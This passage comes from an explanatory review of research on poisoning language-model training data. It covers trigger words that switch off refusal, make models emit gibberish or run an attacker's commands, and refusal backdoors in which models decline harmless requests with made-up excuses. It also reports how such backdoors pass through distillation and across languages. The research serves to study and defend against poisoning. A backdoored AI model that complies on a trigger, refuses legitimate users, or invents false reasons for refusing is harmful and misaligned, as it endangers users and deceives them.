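Most of the effect carried over from films to services and products when the phrase was in the same position as in training, but little of it remained when the phrase was placed at random. The model had learned something closer to "a review that ends this way is positive" than to "this phrase is a good sign". However, this depends on the training. When the phrase always came straight after the tenth word of the training reviews, it worked on at least 83% of negative film reviews from the same collection in every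 position the researchers tried.

The wording results are harder to interpret. One word of the three-word phrase had little effect alone, yet replacing a word with a synonym barely reduced the effect. A model trained on "Give your honest opinion" responded to "truthful" and "sincere" in place of "honest" on more than 99% of negative film reviews from one collection, and to "candid" on 95.61%. On product reviews, it responded to "candid" only 67.17% of the time.

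Raghuram's group takes this to mean that the model represents the synonyms in similar ways. That would support connotation, since the effect would follow the word's meaning rather than its spelling. But the altered phrase still shares three of its four words with the original and appears in the same position. Testing an unrelated adjective in the same slot would show how much of the effect depends on meaning.

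The word need not have any relevant meaning beforehand. In a separate test with single-word triggers, "Xylophone" made the model classify 84.76% of negative film reviews as positive, compared with 8.88% for an unpoisoned model. "Honestly", which fits a review much better, reached 71.38%. Nearly all these results come from a model with 80 million parameters, though the researchers report similar trends at 780 million.

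### Spread without an attacker

Ordinary training can lead a model to use a word where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) taught models one odd text at a time and tracked where its key word appeared afterwards. After learning a text that links the colour vermilion with joy, a model wrote that polluted water is often muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion", and it described sand and human skin as vermilion too.

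The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had the company's Gemini 1.5 Pro model write 1,320 such texts around twelve ordinary words for colours, places, jobs and foods. The texts ranged from plain facts to scrambled nonsense. Each went into the training data while a model was learning something else, either general text or how to follow instructions. The models came from three families, PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. To measure the spread, which they call priming after a similar effect in human psychology, they compared the probability of the key word before and after learning:

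$$S_{\text{prime}} = \text{average over prompts of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{key word})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{key word})}$$

The prompts, such as "The color of the sand typically is", share the key word's theme but are unrelated to the text. If the probability of "vermilion" rises a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the score is 100. A word can therefore have a high score even if the model still rarely writes it.

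The probability that the model gave the key word in its context before training was a better predictor of the spread than the text's length, its readability or the other properties the researchers tried. The word spread when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, but hardly spread at all when it was higher. The pattern held for all three families and was already visible after three exposures, with one exposure every twenty training steps.

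Sun and colleagues then tested whether surprise causes the spread. They added sentences to the texts that had spread most, leading up to the odd claim in smaller steps. This made the key word less surprising without changing the claim. The models still learned the texts, but the spread fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama.

The researchers say they don't yet know why surprise has this effect. One obvious explanation is that a surprising word adds more to the training loss and so causes a bigger change in the model, which might spread further. If so, the spread should increase with how well the model has memorised the text. It did in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

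A colour word spread to answers to questions about colours, but much less to answers about countries or jobs. The link between surprise and spread was also much weaker when the researchers put the odd text in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

These experiments test whether a word appears in the model's output, whereas a trigger word acts from the prompt. They show that a handful of exposures can attach a word to things its training text never mentioned, with no attacker and no false label, but not that "vermilion" became a cheerful word. A company that fine-tunes a model on documents about a new product exposes it to a surprising word many times. If an invented name behaves like Sun's twelve ordinary words, it will normally become attached to some things those documents never mention.

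### Whether a connotation alone moves refusal

None of these experiments measured refusals, but there are reasons to expect an effect. Wan's models failed to flag threats and insults in texts that contained a favourable phrase, and a chat model that rates a request as less harmful might be more likely to answer it. Gemma also once refused to give a tiramisu recipe because of the meaning it had learned for a new word. However, labelling a text as harmful and refusing a request are separate steps in a model.

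There is very little direct evidence that a word's connotation can change what a model refuses. Xie, Song and Luo report in a January 2026 preprint that a made-up word with a harmless connotation can shift a model from refusing to complying. The case is different when training examples openly pair a word with compliance, because the model then learns the change in behaviour directly and the word needs no connotation.

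A fine-tuned model may refuse less simply because the training weakened its refusals in general, not because of the trigger word. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can erode a model's safety training (cited in Jerry Kaplan, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026). Kaplan tested two open models, of eight and nine billion parameters, and found that fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical or financial advice increased their compliance with harmful requests far more than fine-tuning on correct advice did. A fair baseline is therefore a model with equivalent neutral fine-tuning rather than the original model.

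Testing an unfavourable connotation would be the better experiment because the two explanations then predict opposite results. General weakening would reduce refusals, while a word that suggests danger should increase them. One could fine-tune one copy of a chat model on texts that present "tarvel" as dangerous, and another copy on matched texts that present it as unremarkable. None of the texts would contain a request or a refusal. Both copies and the original would then respond to the same borderline requests, once with "tarvel" and once with "morvin", an invented word that none of them was trained on. The refusal rates below are made up.

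| Model | With "tarvel" | With "morvin" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Neutral texts | 13% | 12% | 1 point |
| Danger texts | 31% | 13% | 18 points |

The effect of the connotation is the difference in the last row minus the difference in the row above it:

$$(31 - 13) - (13 - 12) = 17 \text{ points}$$

The "morvin" column shows the general weakening, here seven or eight points. Comparing only the 31% with the original model's 20% would give 11 points and underestimate the word's effect. The requests have to be borderline because a model that refuses nearly everything, or nearly nothing, leaves little room for a word to make a difference.

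Matched controls like this are not unusual. Yan's group used ordinary replies as its control. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of data that gives models a favourable view of a chosen subject such as the United Kingdom, used a second set of texts written by the same model without the instruction to favour the subject.

A difference of 17 points would not show whether the model responds to the meaning of "tarvel" or only to its presence. Testing this would require some requests that use the word for the substance the user asks about and others that use it as the user's surname. If the model refuses just as often in both cases, it has learned to respond to the word regardless of its meaning.

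Kaplan adds two precautions. The first is to sample the same model twice and compare the results, since any gap between them is chance. The second is to run the refusal test with reasoning both on and off if the model can reason before it answers, because reasoning might hide a connotation. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5-9B got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice in its training data rose, but with reasoning on, it looked no different from a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful.

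Freezing the model and training only the new word's embedding, as in the neologism experiments, rules out general weakening altogether. Ordinary fine-tuning can disturb much more than its target. The fine-tuned model that Park and colleagues used for comparison regularly repeated the same string over and over, though they had not searched for the best settings. The surname test would still be necessary with a frozen model, because an embedding has thousands of adjustable numbers, and training could produce values that act on refusal directly.

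## A word that switches refusal off, and how many examples it takes

To link a word directly to compliance, an attacker has to poison some of the training examples. Researchers used to measure the amount of poison as a share of the data, but in October 2025 Souly and colleagues reported that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters far more. In their fine-tuning experiments, a few dozen could make a chat model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared, and using a hundred times more clean data made little difference.

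### 250 documents in pretraining

The group's largest experiment used a simpler backdoor, which taught models to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each model's training text. A model that has only been pretrained has not yet learned to refuse, so a trigger has no refusal to switch off. Gibberish is abnormal at every stage of training, so the researchers could measure the backdoor during pretraining.

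The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 50, the text has a perplexity of 50. Gibberish has high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict from the ones before. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

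With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The larger models had trained on far more clean text, because the researchers used the common ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

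In training curves published by Anthropic, models of all four sizes trained with 500 poisoned documents began to write gibberish between about a quarter and a half of the way through training. With 250, the smallest model began only about three-quarters of the way through, and its final rise of about 240 was roughly half that of the two largest. In most runs the backdoor appeared after 100 to 200 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have ended just before it would have appeared.

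In this experiment, the larger models were trained on more clean text. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out the dilution. To separate the two effects, the researchers also trained the 600-million and two-billion-parameter models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the gibberish appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents. They then resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, with a trigger that switched its output from English to German. The trigger worked about as often with 0.1% of the data poisoned as with 5%, once the model had processed the same number of poisoned examples.

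Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into each batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour. Poisoned examples in the same batch all contribute to a single adjustment.

An attack that needs few examples is not necessarily easy. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting any chosen document into the training data, and that the finding is therefore more useful to defenders than to attackers.

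### Compliance on a trigger

For the fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta that already refuses harmful requests. They trained it to comply with such requests when a three-word nonsense phrase appeared, and to keep refusing them otherwise. The total number of training examples ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. The original model had refused every harmful question used in the tests, so the baseline for compliance was close to zero.

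The paper gives exact rates for one model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned. The model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that didn't, a clean accuracy of 100%. When the requests contained a similar but wrong phrase, it refused 93% of them, so the wrong phrase sometimes worked too.

A tenth of that model's data was poisoned, so its results alone cannot show that the share is unimportant. The evidence for that comes from repeated runs with many combinations of poisoned and clean data, to which the researchers fitted a formula:

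$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-(0.86^{k})}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples and $k$ the number of poisoned ones. As $k$ grows, $0.86^k$ shrinks towards zero, and the influence of $n$ shrinks with it. For a few values of $k$ and $n$, the formula gives these rates:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
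| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Clean data weaken the effect considerably when there are 10 poisoned examples, but hardly at all when there are 30. If the total number of examples grows from 1,000 to 100,000, three or four more poisoned examples are enough to keep the success rate the same.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, though this model needed more of them than Llama did. The researchers could not tell why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains its models. When the trigger was meant to make the model switch to German, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

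The number is "near-constant" only while the training procedure stays the same. In the German experiment, passing 80% took between 20 and 90 examples, depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The order of the data also mattered. Twenty poisoned examples had an effect on Llama at the start of fine-tuning but none at the end, after the clean data. The researchers have no good explanation for this.

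The fitted formulas are also less precise than they look. An automated search picked them from many simple expressions, and the researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced different formulas. The Llama formula cannot exceed 86%, although one model reached 96%. The formula for GPT-3.5 and German passes 80% at 32 to 37 examples, well below the range the researchers report.

Clean accuracy in these experiments covered only harmful requests, so a score of 100% does not mean that the model was otherwise unchanged. The researchers also tested the Llama model trained with 100 poisoned examples on harmless questions that sound harmful. It refused 39% of them, compared with 6% for the original model and 29% for a model with the same amount of fine-tuning but no poison. Most of the increase therefore came from fine-tuning, and with only 100 questions, the remaining ten points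 could be chance.

A later experiment found that a similar number of examples worked in different data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained on a set of 24,500 examples, 90 of them poisoned, complied with over 90% of triggered prompts and almost no others. The study used Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models of up to eight billion parameters.

### Why the number can matter more than the share

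A toy model with one adjustable number shows how clean data can fail to dilute a trigger. All its values are invented. The model gives each harmful request a refusal score, or logit, of 4, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a refusal probability of 0.98. If the trigger is present, the model adds a weight $w$, which starts at zero:

$$p = \sigma(4 + w\,t)$$

Here $t$ is 1 when the prompt contains the trigger and 0 when it does not. The reply in a triggered example complies, so the loss is $-\log(1-p)$, and its slope with respect to $w$ is $p\,t$. With a step size of 0.5, each triggered example changes the weight as follows:

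$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - 0.5\,p$$

The first step lowers the weight by 0.49, half of the current refusal probability. Later steps are smaller because the model already refuses less.

| Triggered examples so far | Logit with the trigger | Refusal probability with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.84 |
| 10 | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| 15 | −1.04 | 0.26 |
| 20 | −1.58 | 0.17 |
| 30 | −2.24 | 0.10 |

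For a clean example, $t$ is 0, so the slope is 0 and the weight doesn't change. Twenty triggered examples therefore have the same effect whether there are twenty clean examples or 100,000. The first five triggered examples barely change the refusal probability, and the next five bring it below one half, which resembles the sudden onset in the real experiments.

### What clean examples do in a real network

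The trigger's tokens also occur in other text, and in a real network every weight that responds to them also processes other inputs. Training on clean examples can therefore affect the backdoor.

Clean examples help keep the backdoor tied to its trigger. Suppose training can also adjust the 4 in the toy model, at the same rate as $w$. Training on ten triggered examples alone then lowers the refusal probability to 0.16 with the trigger, but also to 0.76 without it. Clean examples in which the model refuses harmful requests push the 4 back up.

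Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found a similar pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model. Their payload was a hidden action by a model that operates software. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of 27 backdoored models showed the payload on more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 5 of the other 36 backdoored models.

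Clean data can make a trigger stronger. Earlier work found that a model trained to answer with outdated bird names may start to write as if it lived in the nineteenth century. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 600 such examples, all with the user name Michael. Afterwards, 8.1% of its replies to Michael on other subjects seemed to come from the nineteenth century. Adding 20,000 examples with other user names and current bird names raised that figure to 71.9%, while the rate for other users stayed low.

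Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. The name and the bird question always occur together, so either could account for the odd answers, and training tends to credit the question because it is the larger part of the prompt. Clean examples with the same question and normal answers rule that out, leaving only the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where $L$ is the share of the trained behaviour that appears when the trigger does:

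$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poisoned examples in everything but the trigger and the behaviour. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and $c$ is much larger. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an $L$ of 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76, but adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

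In a real experiment with the same numbers, the rate of the trained behaviour, answering in German, rose from 0% to 72%. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not produce this effect. However, the smaller Gemma 3 4B did learn to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples alone, although the regression model implies that such examples are never enough on their own.

None of these experiments trained a change in refusal, and they do not contradict the Llama result. Souly's group increased the amount of clean data by adding ordinary harmless questions and answers. The group did not vary the number of plain refusals separately from the number of poisoned examples, so the models always had some contrast to learn from. More contrast might have lowered the number of poisoned examples needed. A suspicious batch may have no effect when tested alone but still create a backdoor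 in the full mixture, which is a practical problem for anyone checking training data.

The poisoned share matters more in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, a mathematical analysis by Seddik and Seddik (2026). For a classifier with a single artificial neuron, they calculate how strong a trigger must be if only a share $\pi$ of one class of the data is poisoned. The required strength scales as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the neuron can only add up its inputs, and as $\pi^{-1/4}$ if it can also learn a feature that detects the trigger. If the poisoned share falls to a hundredth of its original size, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the first case and about three times as strong in the second.

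The share of training examples that contain the trigger matters in this analysis because clean inputs also vary slightly in the trigger's direction by chance, which affects the weight learned for it. In the toy model, clean inputs don't vary in that direction at all. Ordinary prompts almost never contain a given nonsense phrase, so such a trigger is closer to the toy model, while the analysis may fit common words better.

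### A trigger planted through human feedback

An earlier attack on refusal seemed to require poisoning a fixed share of the training data. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a trigger that made a model comply with any harmful request. They poisoned human feedback, which people give by comparing pairs of replies. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which reply people prefer, and the chat model then trains to write replies that the reward model scores highly. An attacker who contributes comparisons can train the reward model to give harmful replies higher scores when the trigger is present.

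According to Clarke and colleagues, this failed when less than about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. That requirement is much larger than a few dozen examples, possibly because the trigger must first change the reward model, which must then change the chat model. But the figure does not show that the share of poisoned comparisons mattered rather than their number. Souly and colleagues, who include Rando, note that earlier studies of this kind did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and often reported only a percentage. If the amount of clean data stays the same, a minimum share cannot be distinguished from a minimum number.

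### Training only the assent

A model can learn to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger word, even if its training data contain no harmful replies. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, trained models to respond to a trigger word with the single word "Sure". They then added the trigger to harmful requests that the original models had refused.

Two Llama models, with one billion and eight billion parameters, learned to agree to nearly every request that contained the trigger. In 60–80% of cases they went on to give a harmful answer, although the fine-tuning data contained no harmful answers. Without the trigger, they complied about a fifth as often on average. The effect levelled off near 50 poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. A common English word, a rare one and a Chinese character all worked about equally well as triggers.

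GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure", and at about the same number of examples, but it mostly stopped there. The difference is easier to see if compliance is split into two steps:

$$P(\text{comply} \mid \text{trigger}) \approx P(\text{assent} \mid \text{trigger}) \times P(\text{comply} \mid \text{trigger, assent})$$

The first factor was close to 1 for all three models. The second was 0.6 to 0.8 for the Llama models and close to 0 for GPT-3.5. The first factor also varied less between training runs, which is consistent with the examples having trained it directly.

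In ordinary text, agreeing to a request is usually followed by an answer. Tan and colleagues conclude that the agreement acts as a gate, and that once the Llama models have produced it, they continue as if they had already decided to help. Tan and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 can agree to a request without then fulfilling it because OpenAI trained it more thoroughly for safety.

A simpler explanation may be that GPT-3.5 reproduced the training examples more faithfully, including their ending after one word. Results from one closed model, fine-tuned by an undisclosed method, are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The study also relied on one automated judge of harm and one collection of harmful requests. Still, it shows that a filter that looks for harmful replies in training data can miss this kind of backdoor.

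### Harder behaviours and later training

The number of examples needed also depends on the behaviour. In the *SilentCall* experiments, Pallakonda and colleagues found no working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data, but these backdoors needed many times more examples than Llama's refusals did. Near the threshold, chance played a large part. Four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, despite nearly identical training losses.

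The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to triggers that make a model produce gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, the largest that Souly and colleagues pretrained. They did not test whether a trigger learned in pretraining survives realistic later training, although clean training did weaken triggers in their smaller tests. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier researchers found harder to achieve than gibberish.

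In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then gave each model clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the model run an attacker's command on the user's computer. In a model with four billion parameters and a rare string as the trigger, it survived all three stages. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of the test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a two-hundredth of that amount, the figure fell to 1.4%, even though this was ten times the number of documents that had been enough for a backdoor that produces gibberish. Both figures come from single training runs.

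A trigger made of ordinary text, the kind users' own requests might contain, was much more effective. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, it worked on 13.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at four billion. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones learned more from the same number of poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues expect commercial-scale models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to pretrain one.

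## A word that makes a model refuse harmless requests

Training can also give a trigger word the opposite effect, creating a refusal backdoor that makes a model decline requests it would normally answer. Unlike in the neologism experiments, the user wants an answer and doesn't know that a word in the prompt is preventing it.

An assistant that refuses every request mentioning a certain product is useless to that product's customers. Refusals that fall on one subject or group of people can also amount to censorship or discrimination. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained models to refuse harmless questions about men or the Democratic Party, or questions from gamers or lawyers. With 2% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, Llama 3.1 8B refused about 72% of the targeted questions. With 12% poisoned, four older models of 7 to 13 billion parameters refused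 roughly 88–90% of targeted questions and about 2% of questions on other subjects.

These triggers are subjects and types of user rather than single words, but they show what selective refusal can do in an application. A medical chatbot trained on data that was 1% poisoned refused questions from patients of one ethnic group, which produced a 23-point gap between groups in the rate of helpful replies. In a recruitment system, the model refused to summarise the CVs of one university's graduates. The system then rejected those CVs but selected identical ones from another university.

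### Why a triggered refusal looks ordinary

Many safeguards scan a model's replies for harmful content, and a refusal contains none. Al Mamun and colleagues point out that this kind of attack limits what the model writes, so an output filter has no harmful content to detect.

Ordinary models also refuse harmless requests by mistake, sometimes because of a single word. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added one unrelated harm-related word to the end of prompts that eight ordinary chat models had answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tested Qwen3.5-4B on 20 harmless prompts that it almost never refused. Its refusal rate was 37 points higher with the ten words that had the strongest effect than with neutral words. In nearly all these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

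No one had planted a backdoor in these models, so a user who gets an unexpected refusal has little reason to suspect one. Refusals caused by a backdoor may also resemble ordinary refusals in how the model produces them, not just in their wording. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that refusal backdoors are harder to suppress than other kinds, probably because they overlap with the model's legitimate safety mechanisms.

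### Two ways to learn from a teacher

A refusal backdoor can spread through distillation, in which a smaller or cheaper model (the student) learns to imitate a stronger one (the teacher). A developer may have downloaded the teacher from a public website without knowing how it was trained.

In sequence distillation, the teacher writes replies to a set of prompts, and the student trains on them as in ordinary fine-tuning. In logit distillation, the student instead learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens. (Logits are the scores from which a model calculates those probabilities.) The loss for one reply is

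$$L = \sum_k \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, $k$ runs over the positions in the reply and $v$ over the possible tokens. The loss is zero when the two models agree everywhere.

Logit distillation can pass on tendencies that never show up in the teacher's text. Suppose a common word raises the probability that a teacher starts its reply with "Sorry" from almost zero to 0.002. If the teacher writes one reply to each of 100 prompts containing that word, there is an 82% chance that none of them starts with "Sorry". In that case, a student trained on the replies would learn nothing about the tendency, while one trained on the teacher's probabilities would be trained to match the 0.002 probability on all 100 prompts.

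### What the students inherited

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on refusal backdoors. The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and the 4B version of Google's Gemma 4. Each taught a student of its own size and a smaller one (0.6B for Qwen, 2B for Gemma). The four triggers were the made-up word "BadMagic", the numbers 86465 and 19152, and a combination of three common words. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered prompts.

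Each student trained on a set of 3,000 examples, which were either number sequences to continue or ordinary questions from Dolly, a public collection. Neither set contained examples of the backdoor. The language model GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each student's replies were refusals.

Students trained on the teacher's text inherited essentially nothing. On average they refused 1.72% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the 2.19% for the same models before distillation. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities refused 20.47%. The effect was strongest when they trained on the Dolly questions:

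| Student | "BadMagic" | 86465 | 19152 | Three common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.5% | 10.5% | 17.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 41.5% | 44.0% | 46.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 17.0% | 27.0% | 22.5% | 56.5% |

The refusals depended on the trigger. The Gemma student that refused 85.5% of prompts containing the three common words refused 4% of the same prompts without them.

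The larger student in each family inherited more, but it also started from the same model as its teacher, so the experiment cannot show whether size or the shared starting point made the difference. Most of the figures also come from a single training run.

The three common words worked best because they often appear separately in the Dolly questions, where each can slightly raise the teacher's probability of refusing. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) introduced this explanation in a study of backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Its students complied with less than 6% of triggered requests with existing backdoors, most of which used rare triggers, but with up to about 60% when the triggers combined common words. The number sequences, which contain digits but no ordinary text, gave some further support. With them, the Gemma 4B student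 refused 35.0% of prompts containing 86465 but only 2.0% of those containing the three common words. The Qwen students showed no clear difference between the two triggers.

Rare triggers still passed to students more often in Mansurov's experiments than in De Muri's, although both used logit distillation. Refusal may be easier to pass on than harmful compliance, since the students can already refuse. But the models also differed, and most of De Muri's teachers had much weaker backdoors.

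Other knowledge did pass through text. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on multiple-choice science questions, then had them write answers to the Dolly questions. Training on those answers raised the smallest Qwen student's score on one science test, ARC-Challenge, from 50.00% to 57.25%. Answers from a teacher without the science training left it at 49.23%. The researchers suggest that such knowledge affects a teacher's replies to many prompts, while a backdoor affects them only when the trigger appears. (The evidence from the number sequences is mixed. On a harder science test, the science-trained teacher's advantage was 1.52 points, or three questions out of 198.)

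### When the trigger is already in the prompts

Sequence distillation blocks the backdoor only if the trigger never makes the teacher refuse while it writes the training text. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, put a two-letter trigger into 5% of the distillation prompts, as could happen if a developer collects prompts from a source an attacker can influence. They used older Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with teachers of three or four billion parameters and students of 0.5 to one billion.

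When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Qwen student refused 62% of triggered prompts after training on the teacher's text alone, and 95% after also learning from the teacher's probabilities. A third student trained on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and the same fixed refusal for the triggered ones. It refused only about 10% of triggered prompts.

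The text-trained student and the one without a teacher had the same refusals in their data, so the gap between 62% and 10% must come from the ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that text from a model of the student's own family is easier to imitate than human writing, which leaves the student more capacity to learn the few triggered examples. The training loss was lower on the teacher's text, which fits this explanation, but they have not tested it directly.

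The Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor even without a teacher. When trained on human-written answers and the same fixed refusals, they refused 87–93% of prompts that ended with the trigger. A developer who finds the same backdoor in a teacher and its student therefore cannot assume that the student inherited it, since the student may have learned it from the poisoned prompts and replies.

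The student may also have learned a rule that differs from its teacher's. The Qwen teachers refused almost any prompt that ended in a stray two-letter string, including 99% of those with a wrong string, while their students refused 44% of prompts with a wrong string.

### Refusals in other words

Mansurov and colleagues first measured refusals by exact matching, a common method that counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains the sentence used in the poisoned examples. The students refused in different words, so by this measure every student had a refusal rate of 0.0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts according to the judge.

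The Gemma 4B student trained on the teacher's probabilities for Dolly learned a tendency to refuse without learning the sentence. Across the four triggers, it gave the sentence's tokens an average log-probability of −0.58, compared with almost 0 for the teacher. That is a probability of about 0.56 per token, so a 20-token sentence would have a total log-probability of −11.6, or a probability of about 1 in 110,000.

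Sumit's group could use exact matching because its students' training data contained the sentence, whereas the training data in Mansurov's experiments did not. The judge seems reliable, since the refusal rates it measured for the teachers were within one percentage point of the exact-match rates, and its labels matched human labels on 98% of 50 sampled replies.

Mansurov's group read the reworded refusals from the students trained by logit distillation and found several kinds. Some were generic safety refusals, such as an apology and a statement that the model cannot help. Others were claims not to understand the question, which were especially frequent with the three common words because inserting them at random makes a prompt ungrammatical. There were also claims to lack the necessary capability. Some students treated a harmless task as sensitive, as when one refused to write a sales-forecasting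 algorithm as though programming were forbidden.

The most specific refusals named the trigger and gave a made-up reason for rejecting it. When a request for a database query had "BadMagic" in the middle, a student's response was that the word was not valid in the query language. When a prompt asking for the best countries to visit contained the number 19152, the response treated the number as a mistyped year. In the 1.7-billion-parameter students, such explanations appeared in 5 of 16 refusals for "BadMagic", 6 of 30 for 19152 and 3 of 14 for 86465.

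Versions of the models without this fine-tuning answered these prompts, so the odd word did not make the tasks impossible. The excuses are still believable because "BadMagic" is not a database command. A user would probably assume the word was a typo and remove it. The model would then answer, which would seem to confirm that assumption.

### One trigger in many languages

Earlier work had produced refusals with plausible excuses, and in languages with no poisoned examples. *TUBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, on data in twelve languages. Only the Spanish and Indonesian data contained poisoned examples, in which a harmless closing sentence about liking the topic led to a refusal in English. The researchers then tested the model in all twelve languages, translating the closing sentence into each.

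The refusal rate averaged 74.7% across all twelve languages and about 70% across the ten that were not poisoned, which excludes Spanish and Indonesian. It was above 99% in English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Chinese, 82.3% in Russian and 60.2% in German, but only 34.3% in Japanese, 14.2% in Thai and 7.8% in Korean. He and colleagues attribute the lower rates to BLOOM's pretraining data, which did not include German, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Thai. When only refusals in the same language as the prompt were counted, the average for the ten unpoisoned languages was 49%.

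The trigger transferred between languages more easily in commercial models. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o on data in a single language and tested the same twelve languages, this time with refusals in the language of the prompt. With Chinese data, GPT-3.5-turbo refused 88.7% of triggered prompts on average and GPT-4o refused 99.7%. With French data, GPT-4o refused 99.5%. The two models differed most with Thai data, where GPT-3.5-turbo refused only 3.7% of triggered prompts in other languages and GPT-4o refused 95.0%. If a model represents different languages in similar ways, it probably needs to learn a trigger in only one language for the trigger to work in others.

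A translated sentence keeps the original's meaning but shares few or none of its tokens, so the models cannot have been responding to spelling alone. The name "Obama" and the subject of sports also worked almost perfectly as triggers across languages on both GPT models. Because neither depends on an added closing sentence, these results count against the possibility that the models were responding to any irrelevant closing sentence, much as Sumit's Qwen teachers refused prompts that ended in almost any stray string. The results suggest that a model can link refusal to what a word refers to, and not only to the word itself.

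BLOOM's excuses suited the task because the poisoned examples contained tailored ones. When asked to put a sentence into the passive voice, it replied that it could not rephrase sentences that way. When asked in German to translate a greeting into English, it replied that it could communicate only in English. Its scores on four multilingual tests without triggers changed very little.

### Political words and DeepSeek-R1

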